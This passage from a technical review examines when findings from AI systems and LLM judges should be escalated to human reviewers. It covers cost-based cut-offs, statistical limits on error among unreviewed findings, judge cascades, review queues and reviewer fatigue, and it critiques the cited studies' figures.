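Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty, although the interval for the difference is wide (1.7 to 11.9 units) and there was no gain with smaller budgets. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well. The regression gave the model's prediction about the same weight as five labels for nearly every pair, so the estimated ignorance depended almost entirely on how many real labels a pair already had. The test therefore supports sending experts the cases with the fewest labels, but doesn't show that the more complicated estimate improves on counting labels.

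The model's stated confidence was no use for either purpose. In a separate test, it predicted the rolls of 500 dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, even though its prediction errors were almost the same. Choosing dice for further rolls by lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing them at random.

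When experts disagree because a rule is unclear, the operator can ask whoever owns the rule to clarify it. One decision may then settle many findings. If the rule can't be clarified, a panel vote at least makes the outcome depend less on which expert is available.

### A trained predictor for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. A language model classifies a post or video with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "inconclusive because evidence is missing" and "inconclusive because the policy doesn't cover this case". The researchers propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to improve the guidelines.

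A second, much simpler model then predicts whether the verdict is correct. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" flags. The operator escalates the case if this predicted probability is below a cut-off chosen to minimise cost on held-out data. The researchers also tried asking the language model to reason before answering, but this made it more confident and less well calibrated, so they left this variant out of the results.

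They tested nine language models on videos in 12 languages and seven of them on English texts. The results were clearest for the texts. For GPT-4o mini, the second model raised the AUROC from 0.836, the best result for any single measure, to 0.935. It also cut the number of reviews by more than half, from 331 to 148, in a test set of about 900 judgements, 150 of which were wrong. Judging by the reported F1 scores, the 148 reviews caught about 105 of the errors and the 331 reviews caught about 117.

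The cost figures are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost for GPT-4o mini fell from \$132 with the best single measure to \$38, compared with \$127 for accepting every verdict unchecked. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and each review, then subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches. But caught errors are already excluded from the cost of missed errors, so the formula counts the saving twice.

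The missed errors and the reviews alone cost between \$118 and \$127 in total, depending on which of the reported figures are used. The second model still costs much less than the best single measure, which comes to over \$200, but it saves little or nothing compared with having no reviewers.

Under Chow's rule, a finding should go to a person only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so checking a verdict is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is below 36%. If a yes-or-no verdict is that unreliable and both kinds of error cost the same, the operator can reverse it and save the cost of the review. Escalation would be worthwhile only if reviews were cheaper or some errors were much more expensive. The researchers estimated the cost of an error from the business that a company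 would lose, which may leave out much of the harm to users.

The video results were mixed. For GPT-4o mini, the second model reduced the number of reviews from 107 to 80 and raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.887. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced reviews from 90 to 20 but lowered the AUROC from 0.752 to 0.683. Judging by the F1 scores, the reviewers then caught only about 8 of the 45 errors, compared with 30 without the second model.

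The study also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that all errors are equally serious. The language models it tested are now old.

### Reporting a finding with its doubt stated

The operator can also report a doubtful finding and say how doubtful it is. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) treat declining to classify as a third decision, one that expresses doubt. Their example is tumour diagnosis, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable diagnosis requires expertise. Stating doubt is useful there because the recipient can order another test.

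The choice between stating the doubt in the report and sending the finding to internal review depends on who can check it at lower cost. Suppose a recipient who knows that a finding is doubtful can check it reliably at a cost of 2, while acting on a false finding costs 5. Stating the doubt then has a lower expected cost than a plain report for any finding with confidence below 0.60. At 0.50, it also costs slightly less than the fallible reviewer, who costs 2.25. A perfect internal reviewer who costs 1 would still be better.

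A developer who knows the code may be able to check a reported flaw in minutes, while an outside reviewer would first have to learn how the program works. A member of the public who is warned that a payment is "65% likely to be fraud" may have no way to check it, and is left with the hardest part of the decision. The number of findings matters too, because sending 600 doubtful ones to one developer only moves the review work to someone who may not have agreed to do it.

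Reports should state the corrected probability, since overconfident scores would lead recipients to check too few findings. Giving the reason for the doubt also helps recipients decide what to do next. If they know the log is missing ten minutes, they can look for what happened in that gap, but if the policy doesn't cover the case, looking harder won't help.

Recipients may misread a probability even when it is well calibrated. Madras and colleagues ask how a risk score affects a judge's decision in a bail case, but their experiments don't test this, because in each case either the model or the person decides alone. An operator who wants to report uncertain findings with a probability attached can test its effect directly by including the probability in a random half of the reports and comparing how often recipients in each half act on false findings and ignore true ones.

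## How can the error rate among unreviewed findings be kept under a limit?

Cut-offs based on costs minimise the expected loss, but they don't limit the share of unreviewed findings that are wrong. An operator who has promised customers that at most 10% of unreviewed findings will be false needs a different method. The promise limits the selective risk, which is the error rate among the findings that the system settles without human review. Coverage is the share of all findings that it settles this way. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually raises the selective risk too.

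### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every cut-off. The table gives points on this curve for the batch of 1,000 findings, assuming the operator reports every finding at or above the cut-off and escalates the rest.

| Cut-off | Coverage | False reports | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 60 | 15.0% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 165 | 23.6% |
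| 0.60 | 90% | 265 | 29.4% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 335 | 33.5% |

The curve is flat to the left of the first point. Reporting a random half of the top band would lower coverage to 20%, but 15% of the reports would still be wrong on average, because the score can't distinguish between findings within a band. No cut-off can therefore meet a 10% limit on this batch, so an operator with that limit has to escalate everything or find a better score. Correcting the scores wouldn't help, because the curve depends only on their order.

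Dropped findings also count as settled without human review. If the operator reports the top band and drops the bottom one, 90 of the 500 settled findings are wrong, or 18%. But a miss can do far more harm than a false report, so separate limits for reports and drops are safer. The examples below cover reports, but the same methods work for drops.

### Why a cut-off that passes on a small sample often fails

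Suppose the limit is 20% and the operator has outcome labels for only 100 random findings. About 70 of them will score 0.80 or more. The true error rate among findings at or above that cut-off is 23.6%, but in about 29% of samples of this size, no more than 14 of the 70 will be wrong, so the cut-off will appear to meet the limit. The operator would then report 70% of all future findings without review, unaware that their error rate exceeds the limit.

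Testing many cut-offs makes it more likely that the chosen one breaks the limit, because the lowest cut-off that passes has often passed by chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If 20 cut-offs all break the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Tests on the same labels are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

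The operator can guard against luck at a single cut-off by using an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Let $n$ be the number of labelled findings at or above the cut-off and $k$ the number that are wrong. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest error rate that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

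$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors among $n$ findings if each has a chance $R$ of being wrong. The operator chooses $\delta$, the accepted probability that the bound turns out too low. If none of the $n$ findings is wrong, the formula simplifies to

$$R^{+} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

With 100 labelled findings and a failure probability of 10%, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 2.3% if none are wrong, 3.8% if one is wrong, and 9.1% if five are wrong. In the example with 70 labelled findings, the bound is below 20% only if at most 9 are wrong. If the true error rate is 23.6%, that happens about 2% of the time.

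### Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order

The exact bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance. The simplest way to correct for searching over several cut-offs is to divide $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs, but this makes the bound much looser. With 20 cut-offs, finding no errors among 100 labelled findings would give an upper bound of 5.2% on the error rate instead of 2.3%.

Jung and colleagues avoid this loss with fixed sequence testing, a method from clinical trials. It needs a calibration set, a random sample of labelled items from the same source as the new ones. The procedure has four steps:

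1. Before looking at the labels, choose the limit $\alpha$, the failure probability $\delta$ and a list of cut-offs.
2. For each cut-off $\lambda$, state the hypothesis that the true error rate among findings at or above $\lambda$ is higher than $\alpha$. The test tries to reject this hypothesis.
3. Start with the strictest cut-off. If its upper bound $R^+$ is at most $\alpha$, reject the hypothesis and move to the next lower cut-off.
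4. Stop at the first cut-off that fails, and use the last one that passed. If the first one fails, report nothing unchecked.

Each test can use the full $\delta$. The procedure can choose a bad cut-off only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, because otherwise it never reaches the later ones. The chance that the first bad one passes is at most $\delta$.

The operator uses the whole batch as the calibration set, with a limit of 20% and a $\delta$ of 10%, and first tests a cut-off of 0.95. Sixty of the 400 findings in the top band are wrong, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 17.5% and the cut-off passes. At 0.80, even the observed error rate is above 20%, so the procedure stops and the operator reports only the top band. With 100 labels instead of 1,000, the top band might contain 40 labelled findings, 6 of them wrong. The bound would then be about 25%, and the operator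 could not report any findings, although the band's true error rate is still 15%.

The list also has to start at a cut-off with enough labelled findings above it. For a 10% limit and a $\delta$ of 10%, a cut-off with fewer than 22 labelled findings above it can't pass even if none is wrong. The operator can count the labelled findings above each cut-off without looking at the outcomes.

Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the true error rate among newly accepted items is at most $\alpha$. This bounds the long-run rate, so a single batch can still exceed $\alpha$. If the true rate is exactly 20%, roughly half of future batches will contain more than 20% errors by chance.

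The proof doesn't require risk to rise as the cut-off falls, although they justify the order of testing by noting that it tends to. According to *Learn then Test* (2021), any order fixed in advance controls the chance of a false pass, though some orders find better cut-offs than others. A score that ranks findings badly should therefore make the procedure stop too early and reduce coverage, but it should not break the limit.

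### Meeting a 90% target on real judgements

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with a target of 90% agreement with human preferences. They used a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B judged every pair of summaries, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the pairs on which Mistral-7B was unsure, and GPT-4-turbo judged what remained. All three used Simulated Annotators for their confidence scores.

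Each judge had its own cut-off, which the researchers tested on the calibration items that the earlier judges had passed on. They split the 10% failure probability equally among the three judges. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if all three rates do.

The experiment used 500 calibration items and 1,000 random splits of the data. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the accepted verdicts on the test items matched the human ones.

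| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off of 0.9 on the assumption of perfect calibration | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest cut-off that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with fixed sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method failed in about half of the runs, as expected when the observed error rate is just under the limit, since the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The cascade nearly doubled the success rate and reduced coverage by two percentage points. It also used three judges instead of one, so the improvement may not come only from how the cut-offs were set. The pattern was similar on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With a target of 85%, the cascade succeeded in 91.0% of runs at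 63.2% coverage, compared with 54.4% of runs at 60.9% coverage for GPT-4-turbo with a cut-off based on the observed error rate.

Escalation in this cascade means passing a case to a stronger model, not to a person. On TL;DR, all three judges had too little confidence on the remaining 44.3% of pairs, so the system gave no verdict on them. An operator would presumably send these to people, but the experiment didn't include that step. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a related system that searches the web when the judge's confidence is low and flags the case for human review if it is still low afterwards. That review was not implemented either, so the flagged cases are excluded from the evaluation.

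### Passing uncertain cases to GPT-6

Li and colleagues also built a cascade with no human review. JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders, and if its average confidence is below the cut-off, GPT-6 gives the final verdict. Every pair gets a verdict, so coverage is always 100%.

Li and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.9 on 96 labelled pairs, then tested it unchanged on 1,610 others. The cascade escalated 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV had got wrong. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. These figures imply that about 2% of the verdicts accepted from JEV were wrong, compared with about one in six of GPT-6's verdicts on the escalated pairs. Most of the remaining errors were therefore in pairs GPT-6 had already judged. Human review could catch the most errors there, but Li and colleagues did not test it as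 a final tier.

The limit in this study is also of a different kind. It concerns how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with sending everything to GPT-6. For each labelled pair $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$ over $n$ pairs, Li and colleagues' lower-bound rule picks the lowest cut-off for which

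$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

The cascade is thus allowed to lose at most two percentage points, even on a pessimistic estimate. In repeated simulations, cut-offs chosen from $\bar d$ alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. With roughly 100 labels, the lower-bound rule reduced that share to about 5%.

This bound is approximate. If the cascade and GPT-6 are equally right on all 100 labelled pairs, $s_d$ is zero and the rule sets the possible loss to zero. The exact binomial bound at the same 5% failure probability would still allow a loss on 3% of pairs. The rule therefore has no exact guarantee, only good results in simulations on these benchmarks.

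Li and colleagues then ran the procedure live on two new sets of correctness problems on which JEV was weak. They used 100 labels from each set to choose the cut-offs, 0.95 and 0.99, and tested the cascade on 570 further pairs.

| 570 new pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JEV alone | 76.1% |
| GPT-6 alone | 90.2% |
| Cascade, with 74% of pairs escalated to GPT-6 | 90.2% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 and saved about a quarter of the fee. On the frozen test, where JEV was much stronger, it had saved more than half. The rule evidently escalates more when the first judge is weak. But 9.8% of the final verdicts were wrong, and even sending every pair to GPT-6 would not have kept the error rate within a 5% limit.

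### Conformal methods and average guarantees

Conformal methods use a system's errors on labelled data to limit its errors on new data. They assume that the labelled and new items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this. The main difference from Jung and colleagues' method is that many conformal guarantees hold on average over all possible calibration sets, while their method's guarantee holds for at least 90% of those sets when $\delta$ is 10%.

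Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply this approach to judges that choose between two answers. On the calibration set, each accepted verdict that is right contributes $-\alpha$ to a running total, and each one that is wrong contributes $1-\alpha$. The total has to be −1 or lower. With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted verdicts, this means

$$k(1-\alpha) - (n-k)\alpha \le -1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad k + 1 \le \alpha n$$

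The operator thus counts one extra error, which allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. For a 10% limit and 100 accepted verdicts, the three kinds of rule allow very different numbers of errors:

| Rule | Errors allowed in 100 |
|---|---|
| Observed error rate | 10 |
| SCOPE | 9 |
| Exact binomial bound, 10% failure probability | 5 |

A guarantee that holds on average across calibration sets is easier to meet because good and bad sets can offset each other. If half of them led to an error rate of 8% and half to 12%, at the same coverage, the average would meet the 10% limit. But an operator usually has just one calibration set, and would have an even chance of exceeding the limit.

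Badshah and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on three benchmarks, with 1,000 random splits each. At a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case, so many individual splits were probably above the limit. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge to 54.3% for the largest.

For the smallest judge, using the observed error rate gave only 10.2% coverage and an average error rate of 11.6%. This comparison makes SCOPE's rule look better than it is, because SCOPE used a score averaged over both orders of the answers, while the other method used the probability from a single order. On the same scores, SCOPE's rule is slightly stricter than using the observed error rate and couldn't increase coverage, so the gain in coverage must come from the better score.

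Badshah and colleagues also note that their condition can fail at one cut-off and hold again at a more permissive one. They use the most permissive cut-off at which the condition holds, whereas fixed sequence testing would stop at the first failure.

### Training a better confidence score

If coverage depends so much on the confidence score, it makes sense to train a model specifically to produce that score. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to give higher confidence to verdicts that match human ones than to verdicts that don't. The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under many sets of example labels. Training also adjusts the margin by which the network must separate the two kinds of verdict, because a large margin is hard to achieve on noisy data.

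They used this score in Jung and colleagues' cascade with newer judges (Llama3-8B, then Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-OSS-120B) and set a target of 85% agreement. One of the four datasets, HH-RLHF, contains human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

| Dataset | Simulated Annotators: runs that met the target | Coverage | Trained score: runs that met the target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
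| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 34.1% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 51.8% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 45.8% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The trained score improved both measures on every dataset, but it takes much more computation. With five example labels from each of five people, the network needs the judge's probability for every non-empty subset of each person's examples. That takes 155 runs per item, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. The network also needed about 3,000 training examples for each dataset.

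On TL;DR and HH-RLHF, the success rates for both scores fell well short of the 90% that the theorem guarantees. With a second cascade, the success rate for the trained score was below 90% on all four datasets. These shortfalls are hard to explain. Jin and colleagues attribute them to scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but *Learn then Test* shows that such scores should lower coverage and leave the guarantee intact.

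Measuring success on a limited number of test items explains some of the shortfall. If the test set has as many accepted items as the calibration set, a cut-off that only just passed would meet the target in about 82% of runs, and in fewer if the test set is smaller. The limited number of test items can't explain why plain verdict probabilities on HH-RLHF met the target in none of the 1,000 runs, at 58.6% coverage. Either the calibration and test items were not exchangeable or the procedure differed from the one in the theorem. An operator should therefore test a guarantee on fresh labelled data before relying on it.

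### Choosing among many answers

Some findings require more than a yes or no. A scanner might have to identify which of 20 steps in a transcript caused a failure, so its probability is spread over 20 options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits such a choice into two stages.

The first stage makes a shortlist. For each of $n$ calibration items, the operator records the rank the judge gave the answer people preferred. The length of the shortlist is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these ranks. With 999 items and an $\alpha$ of 10%, that is the 900th smallest. If that rank is 3, a shortlist of the judge's top three answers will contain the preferred one at least 90% of the time. This is a conformal method, and its guarantee holds on average.

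In the second stage, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains. Fixed sequence testing sets the required lead so that, among picks from shortlists that contain the preferred answer, at most a share $\varepsilon$ are wrong. If the limit in each stage is 10%, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often when the judge's top answer has a clear lead. The researchers support this assumption with data but don't prove it.

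On sets of ten candidate answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of the sets when it had to decide them all. With the two-stage method, it decided 64% to 72% of the sets and met the 81% target in more than 95% of splits. With a single cut-off on the same kind of score, it decided 50% to 58% of the sets and met the target in only 72% to 79% of splits.

The reported results for the single cut-off contradict each other. With one of the scores, Llama-3-8B's agreement on Chatbot Arena averaged 74% over the splits, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet 47.6% of the splits reportedly reached 81%. With that mean and standard deviation, at most about 13% could have. An average so far below the target also suggests that the single-cut-off method was not working as its theorem requires. Gaojie Jin and Tianjin Huang worked on both this paper and the one about trained scores,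 so the two are not independent evidence that the standard method fails.

### When the new findings are different

All these guarantees assume that new findings resemble the calibration set, so labels from escalated findings alone can't support a limit on the error rate among reported ones. Even a good calibration set becomes outdated. If the batch's base rate fell to 0.40, as in the earlier example, the top band's error rate would exceed the 20% limit it had previously met.

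Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others. Under this mild change, the cascade still met each target in more than 90% of runs. A change in writing style can have a larger effect. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV's error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate, so a cut-off of 0.9 would meet a 5% limit on the first kind of pair but not on the second.

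### When the average hides a bad group

The overall error rate can stay under a limit while the rate for one group of findings exceeds it, just as scores can be calibrated overall but not within each group. If 30 of the top band's 300 coding findings and 30 of its 100 browsing findings are false, the band's error rate is 15%, which meets a 20% limit, but 30% of the browsing findings are wrong.

Li and colleagues' cascade had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge. The rule based on $\bar d$ chose a cut-off of 0.7 from 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on the 1,340 RewardBench pairs, but 4.8 points lower on the 270 harder JudgeBench pairs. Over all 1,610 pairs, it scored only about 0.1 points lower.

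A separate cut-off for each group solves this if there are enough labels. In the simulations with GPT-6 as the second judge, separate cut-offs for the two benchmarks reduced the chance of losing more than two points overall from about 5% to 0.6%, with 96 labels in total.

### Agreement with people and the cost of a strict limit

The guarantees limit disagreement with the labels, which may be wrong. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of true findings, no amount of labelling will reliably certify a limit below 5%, even if all the scanner's reports are true. It is more dangerous for reviewers to accept the scanner's false findings, because the certified error rate will then be lower than the real one.

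Preference questions may have no correct answer. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each of a sample of chatbot comparisons. An average of 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. People therefore also agreed less on the cases that a system would send them for review.

A strict limit can leave almost every case to reviewers. When Badshah and colleagues lowered their error limit on MT-Bench from 10% to 5%, the share of cases decided automatically fell to 1.8% for the smallest judge and 7.2% for the largest, which would leave at least 92% for people to review.

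Strict limits also require many labels, even if the scanner is excellent. With a failure probability of 10%, certifying a 1% error rate takes at least 230 labelled findings at or above the cut-off, none of them wrong. Certifying 0.1% takes about 2,300.

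## What does routing do to reviewers' workload?

The cut-off formulas assign each review a fixed cost and leave out how long it takes. If a review takes 12 minutes, checking all 1,000 findings in the batch takes 200 hours. An operator who applies the two cut-offs to the raw scores escalates 300 findings, which take 60 hours to review. With corrected scores and a perfect reviewer, the operator escalates 600, which take 120 hours.

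By the earlier figures, the 60 extra hours of review save 105 hours of dealing with false reports. But that saving goes to the people who receive the reports, not to the review team, so a manager who sees only the team's hours would prefer the uncorrected scores. Auditing 100 reported and 20 dropped findings chosen at random, as in the earlier audit sample, takes the team another 24 hours.

### Why half the cases can take more than half the time

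An operator who reports the top band and drops the bottom one without review cuts the number of reviews from 1,000 to 500. Reviewers' hours would also halve only if the settled findings took as long to check as the escalated ones. High-confidence findings are often clear-cut, so a person could probably have checked many of them quickly.

Suppose the 500 settled findings would have taken 8 minutes each and the 500 escalated ones take 16. The average is still 12 minutes, but the escalated half takes 133 of the 200 hours, so the operator saves only a third of the time. If a share $e$ of the findings goes to reviewers and each takes $k$ times as long as the average finding, the share of time saved is $1 - ek$.

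The 8 and 16 minutes are assumptions. Escalated cases may well be harder for people, as they were in Mozannar and Sontag's photograph experiment, but harder cases don't always take longer. An operator should time reviews of a sample of cases from each route before promising any savings.

### How a queue grows near full capacity

Findings arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even when the team has enough hours for all of them. In the simplest model of a queue, a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive independently at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution. If $\lambda$ cases arrive per day on average and the reviewer can complete $\mu$, the mean time from arrival to verdict is

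$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The average number of cases waiting or under review is $\lambda W$. With a capacity of 100 cases a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Mean time to a verdict | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

Going from 95 to 99 arrivals a day adds 4% more work but makes the delay five times as long. A small change to a cut-off could easily cause this increase. With 99 arrivals, the reviewer has room for only one extra case a day, so the backlog from a busy morning can take weeks to clear.

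At 12 minutes each, 100 reviews take 20 hours, so in practice this would be a team of about three people. The formula is still a reasonable guide when the team is busy, because the delay then depends mainly on the team's spare capacity. If arrivals stay above 100 a day, the backlog grows by the excess every day.

### Fixed cut-offs and fixed budgets

Suppose the team can review 100 findings a day, and the scanner normally raises 150 a day in the same proportions as the batch. The operator reports the 60 findings with a corrected score of 0.85 and escalates the other 90. Then the number of findings doubles for five days.

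With fixed cut-offs, 180 findings a day now go to reviewers, and the backlog reaches 400 by the end of the fifth day. When the volume returns to normal, the team can review only 10 findings from the backlog each day, so clearing it takes another 40 working days.

The operator could instead set a daily budget of 100 reviews and fill it in order of expected benefit. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a false report and 20 for a miss, reporting has the lowest expected penalty of any route without review in all four bands. The benefit of a perfect review is therefore the expected penalty for a false report.

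| Corrected score | Findings on a busy day | Expected saving per review | Escalated with fixed cut-offs | Escalated with a budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 3.50 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 2.50 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.65 | 90 | 1.75 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The budget prevents a backlog, but on each busy day the operator reports 80 findings at 0.65 confidence without review, and 28 of them are false. Over five days, these false reports cost 700. Under fixed cut-offs, reviewers check these findings instead, which costs 400. That saves 300 before counting any harm from delay, but findings in the resulting backlog wait a combined 9,000 working days. The budget is therefore cheaper if a day's delay costs more than about 0.03 per finding, which is less than 1% of the cost of a false report.

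Ranking findings for review by expected benefit can give a different order from ranking them by lowest confidence. If a false report of a grave finding has a loss of 20, reviewing a grave finding at 0.85 confidence reduces the expected loss by 3.00, so it should be reviewed before an ordinary finding at 0.50.

A budget also lets the error rate rise with volume. On a normal day, 15% of the unreviewed reports are false, but on a busy day 23% are (46 of 200). An operator who has promised to keep this rate below 20% would have to pay for overtime or hold some reports back.

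### Taking the queue into account

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that sends posts to human review more selectively as the review queue grows. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically use fixed cut-offs, although the numbers of posts and available reviewers both fluctuate.

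Their rule escalates a post of type $k$ when

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected harm per period if the system decides alone, and $\ell_k$ is the number of periods for which people will see the post. $Q_k$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a weight that the operator sets. When few posts are waiting, the rule escalates even posts with little expected harm. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected harm to join it.

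Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time. There were two types of post, one usually harmless and the other borderline. Given the distributions they used, the expected harm of deciding without review was about four times as high for the borderline type. The rule therefore lets the queue of borderline posts get about four times as long as the queue of usually harmless ones before it stops escalating that type.

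The rule's average loss stayed close to a benchmark that accounts for the limited number of reviewers. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing. The gap was larger when posts stayed in view longer. The simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and used no data from a real platform.

A second simulation showed how the order of review can stop a system from learning. One version of the rule had to estimate harm from the posts that people had reviewed. It never sent posts of the second type to a reviewer, because the queue for the first type was always longer. About 95% of the second type were harmful, but the system could not learn this without reviews. Lykouris and Weng solved the problem by moving posts of uncertain types to the front of the queue, one at a time. An operator with a daily budget could similarly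 reserve some reviews for a random audit.

### Limits for each reviewer

When reviewers have different skills, total capacity is only part of the problem. If one analyst is better than everyone else at every kind of case, a rule that picks the best person for each case will send that analyst every case. DeCCaF, a fraud-review method by Alves and colleagues, avoids this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once.

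The method first uses a classifier to estimate the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second model, trained on the team's past verdicts, estimates each analyst's chance of being right about each case. A solver then assigns the cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit for the batch. Training for both models gives more weight to cases where errors cost more. The operator can change the limits each day without retraining either model, for example when an analyst is on holiday.

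The table shows results for the researchers' main cost setting, where a missed fraud costs 1 and wrongly rejecting a legitimate application costs 0.057. Costs are per 100 alerts. The model that raises the alerts flags 5% of legitimate applications in the first column and 15% in the second.

| Who decides | Cost at 5% | Cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
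| Best choice for each case, then the next best when that one is full | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF's cost averaged about 9% lower than with case-by-case assignment and 13% lower than with random assignment across all six combinations of costs and alert rates. In one of the six, it was no better than random assignment.

These savings come from fewer errors, not from less work for analysts. All three methods that used analysts sent them about nine-tenths of the alerts, and the costs leave out the analysts' time. In the 5% column, DeCCaF's cost is 1.18 lower than the classifier's, for about 90 reviews. The reviews would save money overall only if each cost less than about 1.3% of the cost of a missed fraud. The applications and analysts were synthetic, and most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

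DeCCaF limits the number of cases each analyst gets, so two analysts with the same limit could have very different amounts of work. Alves and colleagues warn that the system might give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

### When accuracy falls during a shift

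A daily limit assumes that reviewers are as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption and make accuracy depend on the number of cases already handled. In their model, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - m)}}$$

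Here $\rho$ is the number of cases handled, $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy, $m$ is the midpoint of the decline, and $k$ sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example settings, with a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after five cases. It falls to 85% by the 38th case and 73% by the 60th.

The FALCON system receives each image together with the number of cases the person has already handled, and learns when to hand the image over to them. During training, a penalty keeps the share of cases the person decides close to a target. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage.

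Zhang and colleagues assumed the fatigue curves rather than measuring them. They took the general shape from psychology research, drew the exact values at random from chosen ranges, and simulated the human answers. Some of the ranges are severe; on one dataset, the lowest accuracy is between 40% and 50%. In the simulation, every case adds the same amount of fatigue, however difficult, and people recover only between sessions.

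The existing methods assume constant accuracy, so they were at a disadvantage in a simulation where accuracy fell. The results show that tracking fatigue helps if fatigue behaves as the model assumes. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, compared with a typical 50, but one example can't establish how accuracy falls with fatigue. An operator could measure this by placing cases with known answers at random points in reviewers' shifts.

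### Alert volume in security operations centres

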